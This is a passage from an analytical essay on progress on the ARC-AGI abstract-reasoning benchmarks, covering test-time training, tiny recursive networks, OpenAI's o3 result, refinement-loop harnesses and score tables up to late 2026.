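0 0 2  -->  6 0 0           0 0 0  -->  0 0 0
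6 0 0       6 0 2           0 7 0       7 0 0
```

The cells now slide left instead of falling. This rule is different but still consistent, as long as every other grid in the exercise gets the same transformation. A network that trains on many such copies can't succeed by memorizing that 6s end up in the left column.

A square has eight symmetries, which are four rotations, each with or without a mirror image. If the falling puzzle had a third demonstration, there would be three pairs to hold out, and combining these with eight symmetries and ten color swaps would make 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 exercises. Ten colors can be rearranged in over 3.6 million ways, so more exercises would be easy to make, but Akyürek and colleagues stopped at 250 per puzzle to save computation. None of the exercises contains the hidden answer, because they all come from demonstrations that every solver receives.

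In step 3, training raises the probability that the network gives to each piece of the correct output. These gains multiply across cells. In a nine-cell grid, raising the probability of the right color in each cell from 50% to 95% raises the chance of getting the whole grid right from about 0.2% to 63%. Akyürek and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, separately for each puzzle.

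The vote in step 5 has two rounds. The first keeps the three most common answers under each transformation, and the second selects the two most common of those as the permitted attempts. This method came close to the score from always picking the right answer when it was among the candidates.

### What each step contributed

Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using a Llama model with a billion parameters and 80 public evaluation puzzles:

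| Version | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Errors counted only on the held-out output | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Each pair trained on alone, with no worked examples | 18 |
| No rotations, reflections or color swaps | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The transformed copies mattered most. They also relied most on human knowledge, since someone had to know that an ARC rule usually still makes sense after a rotation or a change of colors. The shared adapter probably did worse because ARC puzzles are such similar inputs that training the network on one interferes with training it on another.

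On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, test-time training and voting raised the score of a larger, 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% with a network from BARC, a rival system. Adding BARC's program-writing component raised the score to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%, but the combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set. The semi-private puzzles are harder, and Llama's pretraining data may also have included the public ones.

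Model size mattered less after test-time training. Larger Llama models did better beforehand, but afterwards the models with one and three billion parameters scored the same. A network with 50 million parameters, one of those released as *arc tiny transformer models*, solved 9.0% of the public evaluation puzzles with a single direct answer. With test-time training, 128 candidate answers and two attempts, it solved 47.75%. The Llama model that scored 47.1% has about 160 times as many parameters.

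### Networks that start from random weights

Akyürek and colleagues' networks had been trained on a great deal of text and many synthetic puzzles before the test. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC uses neither and has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set (its scores across ARC-AGI-1 range from 20 to 34%) and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

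CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. Suppose someone wants to send the falling puzzle to a friend. Spelling out a 3 by 3 grid in ten colors takes about 30 bits, so the two demonstration outputs take about 60. If the sender can state the rule in fewer than 60 bits, the message gets shorter, because the friend can use the rule to work out the outputs from the inputs. Training favors short descriptions by penalizing both the information the network stores and the errors that would need correcting. The network's answer to the test is the grid that the compressed description implies. The network starts with random weights, but Liao and Gu built some of the puzzles' symmetries into its design.

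In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and scored 41% on the public evaluation set. Sapient credited the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details. ARC Prize measured 32% on the semi-private set, then replaced or removed parts of the system to find the source of the score. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer, the standard design behind language models, came within about five points of HRM when it replaced the two modules.

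HRM feeds its answer back into itself and revises it, a less publicized step that mattered more. Allowing one revision instead of none added 13 points. Most of the benefit came during training. When limited to a single pass at test time, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

HRM also differs from a language model in its input. When it answers, it gets one input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle and the transformation, without any demonstrations. It has to learn the label's meaning during training, so the rule has to be in the weights, and HRM can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

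Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network that keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes. It revises the notes several times and then the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. With 7 million parameters, TRM reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes a substantial fraction of the ARC-AGI-1 score to transformed copies and majority voting rather than to the revisions.

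Mithil Vakde, an independent developer, then got nearly the same result without any recursion. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. An earlier version with 28 million parameters, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs and scored 27.5% for about $2. In the newer model, replacing a three-dimensional encoding of each cell's position with a one-dimensional one cut the score from 44% to 24%. This fits the earlier evidence that reading grids as strings of digits lowered language models' scores.

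Vakde objects to calling TRM a model of 7 million parameters, because its puzzle labels have over 100 million trained weights of their own. The objection seems fair because, although only a few of those weights are active on any one puzzle, they store what is specific to that puzzle.

### Which puzzles the networks had seen

CompressARC, HRM, TRM and Vakde's transformer are all described as "trained from scratch", but only CompressARC starts each puzzle with no previous training on ARC. The other three trained on hundreds of puzzles together, including the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles.

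| Network | ARC-style puzzles it trained on | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle at hand | 20% |
| HRM | 400 training, 160 ConceptARC, and the demonstrations of 400 evaluation puzzles | 41% |
| TRM | Training, ConceptARC, and the demonstrations of evaluation puzzles | 45% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI and ConceptARC, including the demonstrations of evaluation puzzles | 44% |

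Some critics called this training on the test. They were wrong if they meant that the networks saw the answers, since the developers withheld the test outputs. On Hacker News, Vakde, posting as evilmathkid, compared the method to carrying a textbook into an exam and learning from scratch there. But the network also trains on the worked examples from all the other test puzzles, which makes the test easier than one that presents each puzzle separately.

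When ARC Prize trained HRM on the evaluation puzzles alone, without the other 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that learning carried over from one puzzle to another contributed little. That conclusion looks too strong, because the network could still learn from 400 puzzles at once. When Vakde trained the transformer on each puzzle separately, the score fell from 44% to 20%, so more than half of the score depended on other puzzles.

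Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, ran a similar test on TRM and on VARC, a network with 18 million parameters that treats each grid as an image. They trained each network on one evaluation puzzle at a time, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on the 400 public training puzzles. TRM's best score was 19.6% without the pretraining and 37.5% with it. TRM therefore needed other ARC puzzles to reach its best score, though not massive pretraining. This makes it poor evidence for Vahdati and colleagues' reading that training on individual puzzles can replace large-scale pretraining.

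VARC depended much less on pretraining, scoring 35.5% from random weights and 40.0% with pretraining. These are single runs on public puzzles, but the first score is the best evidence in this group against the coverage claim. The network trained only on a few demonstrations of each puzzle and their transformed copies, and it still solved more than a third of the set. A skeptic could answer that the copies cover the rule densely, though they all derive from about three examples. The efficiency claim holds up better, since VARC needed about 300,000 presentations of those examples for a typical puzzle.

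ARC-AGI-2 remained hard for small networks for longer. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) started with a TRM that scored 10% on the public evaluation puzzles. After further training on the hidden puzzles, within the contest's computing limits, the model scored 6.67% on them. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports a higher public score, about 15%, after doubling the training and adding generated examples. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and lists URM, a larger related model, at 53.8% and 16.0%.

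The winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25% on the private set. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That leaderboard uses the semi-private set, whose puzzles are not public, so the score shows that a small network can go well beyond TRM's 8%. However, Faisal gives no details of the training data, so it is hard to judge how new the puzzles were to the network. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) objects more broadly that systems trained on ARC puzzles absorb the benchmark's distribution into their weights.

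### Whose prediction was it?

Skeptics can reasonably count test-time training as a success for Chollet, who had said that a solver must adapt to each new task. Networks with fixed weights did badly, and similar networks did much better once they could update their weights for each task. Chollet and colleagues describe the adapted weights as a "task-specific solver program" and the training as related to program search, except that it adjusts weights instead of code. Vahdati and colleagues see support for Chollet's view that progress needs different architectures more than larger models.

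Defenders of deep learning can point out that the system adapting to each puzzle is a neural network trained by gradient descent, the method the skeptics said was insufficient. Cole and Osman argue for treating training as part of how a network answers a question, rather than as a step that ends before the network sees the question. Vakde had expected that a score of 45% would require new ideas, but reached that score with a transformer, and suspects that researchers underestimated deep learning.

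The defenders have the better case on the architecture claim. These systems contain no hand-built search over grid operations, and they solved around half of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. "Different architectures" also describes the change badly, because a plain transformer nearly matched HRM and Vakde's transformer matched TRM. The main change was the timing of the training. Calling the resulting weights a program would again make the claim too broad for any result to refute.

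The evidence supports Chollet's point about adaptation, which doesn't depend on the architecture claim. It also gives some support to the scaling claim, because adaptation achieved what a larger model with fixed weights had not. The strongest objection to giving Chollet full credit is that people chose the rotations and color swaps, and without those transformations the billion-parameter model solved less than half as many puzzles.

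A weaker version of the architecture claim, that symbolic methods are a useful supplement, also survives. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Some of that gain would come from adding any second solver, since different solvers make different mistakes. For instance, pooling three separately trained copies of the 50-million-parameter transformer raised its score from 47.75% to 51.5% with no symbolic component.

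The two kinds of solver also solve more of the same puzzles than they used to. BARC's network originally solved 42.2% of the puzzles that its program-writing component could solve. With Akyürek and colleagues' version of test-time training, it solved 73.5%.

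## Reasoning models and the o3 result of December 2024

On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced that an unreleased OpenAI model called o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same set. As far as outsiders can tell, o3 adapted by writing long chains of reasoning before it answered, and its weights stayed fixed, unlike those of the networks in the previous section.

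### How a reasoning model works

An ordinary language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it answers directly, it must in effect have found a puzzle's rule by the time it writes the first cell. Asking it to reason step by step lets it use more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. But pretraining only taught it to predict text, which rarely includes the guesses people tried and dropped.

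A reasoning model is a plain model that has had a further round of training by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever earns a reward more likely. The simplest version works like this:

1. The developer picks problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in math and coding.
2. The model writes several chains of steps for each problem, ending each chain with an answer.
3. The program marks the answers right or wrong.
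4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write chains like the successful ones.

Nobody has to label the individual steps. If chains of thought that recheck earlier steps reach the right answer more often, the model will learn to recheck its steps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used something close to this simple version to train R1-Zero, which it published in January 2025. A related model, R1, also learned from chains that human experts had labeled. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3, the plain model both were built on, scored about 40% on a 2024 math contest, while R1-Zero scored 71% and R1 scored 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning.

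On an ARC puzzle, a reasoning model can propose a rule, test it on the demonstrations and look for another if the rule fails. Unlike Greenblatt's method, it checks the rule in words instead of running a program, so it can make mistakes in checking.

Developers can also use more computation on each problem. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes the main techniques, which systems often combine. The simplest is to let one chain of thought run longer. A system can assemble a chain from parts, for example by having a second model grade each step and backing up when the grade is poor. It can also write many complete chains separately and choose the answer by majority vote. The companies mostly don't disclose which of these techniques they use.

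### Modest scores from o1 and R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) with those ARC Prize published in January 2025 for the full version of o1 and for DeepSeek's models.

| Model | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (plain) | not given | not given | 5% |
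| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (plain) | not given | not given | 14% |
| o1-preview | not given | not given | 18% |
| R1-Zero | 11,000 | $0.11 | 14% |
| R1 | 6,000 | $0.06 | 15.8% |
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | $0.43 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | $0.79 | 31% |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | $1.31 | 35% |

Reasoning training by itself did not produce a large jump in scores. R1-Zero did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from Anthropic that took about 20 seconds per puzzle. ARC Prize nevertheless compared the new models with GPT-4o's 5%, which it called "the pinnacle of years of pure LLM [large language model] scaling", although its own September table had Sonnet at 14%. Longer chains of thought did help. From low to high effort, o1 gained almost nine points each time its token use doubled.

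Grid size explains some of the failures. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas took a puzzle that the smaller model o1-mini could solve and duplicated every row and column. The rule stayed the same, but o1-mini consistently failed on the enlarged copy. Language models still have trouble reading grids as digits even when they reason at length, and a larger grid has more digits to copy correctly.

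ARC Prize gave the September scores an interpretation close to the coverage claim. It granted that writing out steps lets a model combine things it has learned. But it described the change as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", and expected o1 to keep struggling with problems that required a new kind of reasoning.

### What ARC Prize measured in December

OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test o3 at two settings, with either 6 or 1,024 samples (complete attempts at an answer) per puzzle. The results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

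| Set | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation, 400 puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |

On the semi-private puzzles, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at the smaller setting and 57 million at the larger. Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the larger setting gave o3 more attempts without lengthening its reasoning in each. The extra attempts roughly halved the failures, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but each doubling of the number of attempts added only about 1.6 points on average. A single sample was already two and a half times as long as o1's output at high effort. These figures suggest that most of o3's lead over o1 came from longer or better reasoning chains, and less from taking many samples.

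The jump also looks smaller when o3 is compared with other methods rather than with GPT-4o. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives the best earlier score as 53%. Jeremy Berman had reached it by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which generates new candidate solutions from the better earlier ones. Chollet noted in the o3 announcement that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private set.

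It is hard to say what the test cost, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize had to multiply the tokens by the price of some comparable model, and it changed the comparison twice:

| Price used | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro's price, from March 2025 | $200 | about $34,000 |
| o3-pro's price, from December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

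(The $34,000 is calculated from the same price per token.) At the March price, the smaller run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the leaderboard on which ARC Prize had placed it first. The revised table in the announcement gives $66,772 for the smaller run on the public puzzles. This matches the March price, so the figure seems not to have been updated in the last revision. The programmer Simon Willison noted the original figure, $6,677, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024). The token counts are a more reliable measure of how much work o3 did.

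OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which ARC Prize described as straightforward for people.

### Why the released o3 scored lower

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse than the December version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model often timed out. It returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using that number because the answers that arrived first tended to come from easier puzzles. The warning proved justified in June, when ARC Prize listed o3 at high effort with a score of 60.8%, at a cost of $0.50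 per puzzle.

OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, now called o3-preview. The released version could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computation available for each problem. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, but ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public.

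Because all of this changed at once, the drop from 75.7% to 60.8% doesn't measure the effect of any single change, including the lack of training on ARC puzzles. The released model solved 12 times as many hidden puzzles as GPT-4o with no direct training on ARC, at fifty cents a puzzle, so most of the gain didn't require that training.

### The argument over o3-preview

Chollet had argued for five years that systems of this kind could not adapt to new problems. In the ARC Prize announcement he wrote that o3 could, and called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

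In Chollet's view, a language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, and a prompt retrieves one for the model to apply. That works for any problem the stored programs cover, but a new problem requires combining them into a new program. Chollet thought that o3 did this by searching among possible chains of reasoning, with a second model judging which ones looked promising, though he acknowledged that this was speculation. He was more certain that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

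He had two reservations about the method. A chain of reasoning in English can't be run like a computer program, so another model has to evaluate it, and that model may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 depended on chains labeled by human experts. R1-Zero weakened the second reservation within about a month, because it learned without human-labeled chains and scored within two points of R1. ARC Prize then predicted that a scaled-up system of the same type could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human-labeled chains.

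Chollet's verdict also does not fit well with ARC Prize's statement in September that o1 was "not a departure from the broader paradigm of fitting a curve to a distribution". In December Chollet credited the whole o series with being able to recombine knowledge. OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 or o3 worked, so the change of view must have been based mostly on the score.

Marcus and Mitchell objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles, that the runs were very expensive, and that so much sampling looked like brute force.

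One reply to the first objection is that ARC's public training set exists for training, and most of the small networks trained on it too. Using it was allowed, but it still weakens the comparison with people, who need no practice puzzles, because 300 puzzles could teach a model what sorts of rules to expect. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version without this training and did not know how much the training had helped. The released o3 is the nearest substitute for that test, and its score limits how much of the December result the 300 puzzles can explain.

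Chollet denied that the scores were merely brute force. Mitchell had argued that better abstraction needs less search, and by that standard o3 compares well with earlier methods. GPT-4o had needed about 8,000 programs per puzzle to solve half of a sample of the public evaluation set, while o3 solved 83% of the full set with six samples. This comparison understates o3's search, though, because each sample ran to tens of thousands of tokens, in which the model could try and discard many ideas. The brute-force charge fits the 1,024-sample run better, since it used 57 million tokens per puzzle to gain 12 points. Even that run was not blind enumeration of the kind used in 2020. In September, ARC Prize had estimated that beating the benchmark with Greenblatt's program-writing method would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

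The objection about cost was right at the time. Chollet estimated that a human solver cost roughly $5 per puzzle, but he expected machines to become competitive fairly soon.

Others thought the result vindicated deep learning, since a general language model had overtaken solvers built for ARC. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, but cautioned that outsiders needed to know more about how o1 and o3 worked.

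### Higher scores at much lower prices

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost of the earlier 88% score at roughly $4,500 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% by February 2026.

Prices then fell much further. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle for a model from July 2026. That is slightly above o3-preview's best score, at about 1/200,000 of the cost. Estimates of o3-preview's cost differ by a factor of ten, but the drop is very large under any of them. Part of the saving may come from familiarity with the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that recent models may have trained on so many ARC-like tasks that they need to adapt less at test time.

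The effort setting also matters less than it did for o1. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84.0% at its low setting, five points below its maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for Anthropic's model at both high and maximum effort.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Each missed only one or two of the 100 puzzles, and because their scores are identical, they may have missed the same ones. The benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but it still separates the weaker ones, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 22.7% in October 2026.

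### Plain models and the scaling claim

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest base models of March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The paper gives no scores beside that statement, but ARC Prize had published some for plain models in June 2025:

| Model | Type | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Plain | $0.002 | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Plain | $0.008 | 4.4% |
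| Grok 3 | Plain | $0.009 | 5.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Reasoning | $0.010 | 16.5% |

The most useful comparison is between the two Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI. The smaller one, which reasoned before answering, scored three times as high as the larger one for almost the same price. This clearly illustrates the skeptics' claim about scaling, although the two models probably differed in more than size and reasoning.

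These scores are old by the standards of late 2026, and the comparison has become harder to repeat. Companies seldom disclose how large their models are. The leading models also go through reasoning training, so switching off their reasoning doesn't turn them back into base models, and a model can still score well with its reasoning off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 35.2% on the benchmark's interactive games under one test condition and 96.7% under another. Astra could also carry notes or earlier work from one move to the next, so these results don't show a base model succeeding by size alone.

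The o3 result therefore does not refute the scaling claim, which was only about model size. OpenAI had also added a different kind of training and used far more computation per puzzle. The years of scores near 5% were fair evidence that direct answers from larger models would not be enough, although Sonnet's 14% shows that the plain models did not all do as badly as ARC Prize suggested.

The evidence gives less support to Marcus's broader view that progress required "a more fundamental rethink", because reinforcement learning was an established technique and DeepSeek applied it to one of its existing networks. The result also fits Sutton's essay.

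### Was it still deep learning?

Chollet wrote that o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything". He seems to have meant the whole system, including its training and search, rather than just the design of the network, which is the usual meaning of architecture. His remark therefore supports the architecture claim less than it appears to. Nothing public shows that o3's network design was new. R1-Zero has the same network design as V3, because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further.

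ARC Prize continued to describe o3 as partly symbolic, again counting a chain of English sentences as a program. In its June 2025 post, it listed o3 among systems that merge deep learning with program synthesis, but placed it closer to the deep learning end.

ARC Prize doesn't add a symbolic component to the commercial models it tests on ARC-AGI-1. It sends the puzzle and receives a grid, and it gives the model no code interpreter or other tools. A company could still secretly run a hand-designed search on its own servers, though a price of two cents per puzzle leaves little room for a large one. The 1,024-sample run must have included some procedure for choosing one answer from many. But voting among samples requires no knowledge of grids or rules, whereas Wind's program had that knowledge written into all 142 of its operations.

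The architecture claim has failed for puzzles of this kind, since the best models now solve nearly every puzzle in the semi-private set. Marcus may still have been right about what the task requires, because reasoning models may succeed by having learned to build and manipulate the structured models he called for in 2020. But he had doubted that networks would reliably learn to do this from examples.

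## ARC-AGI-2 and repeated checking of candidate answers

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have one main rule, such as "objects fall down". A model that solves nearly all of them might still fail when several rules depend on one another. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 partly to test this. That spring's reasoning models scored about 3% on the hidden puzzles. By November 2026 the best model scored 95.8%. Some of the early progress came from refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the demonstrations and revises it.

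### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and colleagues started on the new version in late 2021. They kept the grid format and the restriction to core knowledge. According to ARC Prize's changelog, the evaluation sets no longer contain any puzzle that an entry solved in the 2020 Kaggle contest, where most of the successful entries used brute-force search. The new puzzles have larger grids with more objects, and most combine several ideas. Chollet and colleagues describe four kinds of combination and give a public puzzle for each:

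- Several rules at once (puzzle 898e7135): the solver crops the grid to a framed rectangle, rescales the colored objects, and puts each one into the hole of the same shape inside the frame.
- Dependent steps (cbebaa4b): the solver places objects one at a time, and where each one goes depends on where the last one went. It is virtually impossible to say where the fifth object belongs without placing the first four.
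- Rules that depend on context (b5ca7ac4): the solver picks out the shapes and stacks them at one side of the grid. A cue such as the color of a shape's outline determines which side.
- Symbols defined within the puzzle (e3721c99): colored rectangles with holes in them serve as a key. A shape with two holes takes the color of the rectangle with two holes.

All four make blind search harder. If the cells in the falling puzzle moved down in some grids and up in others, depending on the border color, a search program would have to find both rules and the test for choosing between them.

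ARC Prize also tested the puzzles on people, which it had never done systematically for ARC-AGI-1. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at single test inputs and got 62% of them right. A puzzle entered the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize's human score of 100% therefore describes a group, and Epoch AI, a research organization, puts the average participant at 60%. The puzzles also take people longer. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives about five, compared with half a minute for ARC-AGI-1.

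ARC Prize used the results of human testing to sort the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point. This makes scores on different sets easier to compare than they were for ARC-AGI-1, although a model may still have seen the public puzzles in training.

### The first scores

Chollet and colleagues list these semi-private scores as of May 14, 2025:

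| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 system | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Wind's 2020 program | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| o1-pro, low effort | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7, with 8,000 tokens for reasoning | 21.2% | 0.9% |

A score of 3% means solving three or four puzzles out of 120, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. The table therefore doesn't show that o3 was better at these puzzles than a brute-force program from 2020. Plain language models scored 0% at the time, according to Epoch AI.

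ARC Prize (2025) reported in its launch post that reasoning systems could consistently find and apply rules when a puzzle had only one or very few, but struggled when rules interacted. On the puzzle with the colored key, the systems checked for symmetry and tried mirroring the grid, but did not identify that the rectangles stood for something else.

The drop in o3's score was good evidence for the coverage claim as of spring 2025. o3 solved half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, even though both sets used the same format and core knowledge. The drop was weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, partly because ARC Prize had designed some of the new puzzles to target the weaknesses of existing systems.

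### How a refinement loop works

Late in 2025, the startup Poetiq built a harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised its score on the semi-private puzzles from 31% to 54% without changing the model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* outlines how the harness works:

1. The model reads the demonstrations and writes a program for the rule.
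2. The harness runs the program and checks whether the results are correct.
3. If they are not, the system fixes the program and tries again.
4. The harness combines the results of several independent runs.

In the falling puzzle, a first program that moves every colored cell to the bottom row would lose one of the two 6s in the second demonstration. That error suggests cells should stack, and a program that stacks them would pass both demonstrations, which would end the loop.

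A program that stacks the items in reverse order would also pass the check and end the loop. Combining several runs helps only if more of them choose the natural order than the reversed one. The loop's reliability is therefore limited by its check, which on ARC covers about three examples.

Greenblatt's 2024 method already used this loop with a single round of corrections, but it needed thousands of programs per puzzle on an easier benchmark. The main change by late 2025 was the model.

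In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues give the cost as $0.81 per puzzle for Gemini 3 Pro alone and $31 with the harness, so gaining 23 points multiplied the cost by about 38. Part of the gain might have come from the extra computation rather than from checking programs by running them. As a rough comparison, Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own slower reasoning mode, scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle. Poetiq's harness scored higher for less than half the price, which suggests that running the programs contributed something.

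Two other developers had built systems that improve a population of candidates over several rounds. Jeremy Berman, whose earlier system wrote Python, switched to rules written in English and had separate agents generate, test and revise up to 40 candidates per puzzle. Eric Pang stayed with Python but saved useful programs in a library for reuse on later puzzles. The library held 538 programs from 1,000 training puzzles and cut calls to the language model from 36 to 10 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues report ARC-AGI-2 scores of 29.4% for Berman and 26.0% for Pang.

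ARC Prize (2025) summed up the year as "refinement is intelligence". Chollet and colleagues use "refinement" broadly enough to cover test-time training, the Tiny Recursive Model and long chains of reasoning as well as program-writing loops. Nearly every method that had done well on ARC since 2024 fits that description, so it is hard to imagine a success that would have counted against the slogan. They also make the more useful point that refinement loops depend on a way to check answers, which every ARC puzzle provides but many practical tasks lack.

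Like Greenblatt's system, Poetiq's harness combines a neural network with a loop that people designed. Its 23-point gain supports the weaker version of the architecture claim, that symbolic tools are a useful supplement. But the advantage was brief, because in December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle with no outside harness. ARC Prize had expected companies to build such loops into their own systems, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did so for GPT-5.2 Pro.

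### From 3% to 96% on the semi-private puzzles

The scores below come from Vahdati and colleagues for the period up to February 2026 and from ARC Prize after that. ARC Prize's leaderboard is public, but these scores are for its semi-private puzzles, which are hidden.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
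| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Early 2026 | Land's ensemble | 72.9% | $38.90 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, newer version | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | not given |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | not given |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | not given |
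| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |

Land's ensemble was another elaborate harness, in which models from three companies wrote programs, a sandbox ran them, and further model calls ranked the candidate answers. As with Poetiq's harness, a single, cheaper model soon overtook it. In these cases, harnesses reached a given score somewhat earlier than models did alone, but they cost more.

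The top three models are within two or three puzzles of one another, so their order means little. Repeated runs of a single model also vary. ARC Prize's results for DeepSeek V4 Flash include several public puzzles that the model solved at high reasoning effort but missed at maximum effort. Overall, though, going from low to maximum effort raised its score by 15 points on ARC-AGI-2, compared with five on ARC-AGI-1.

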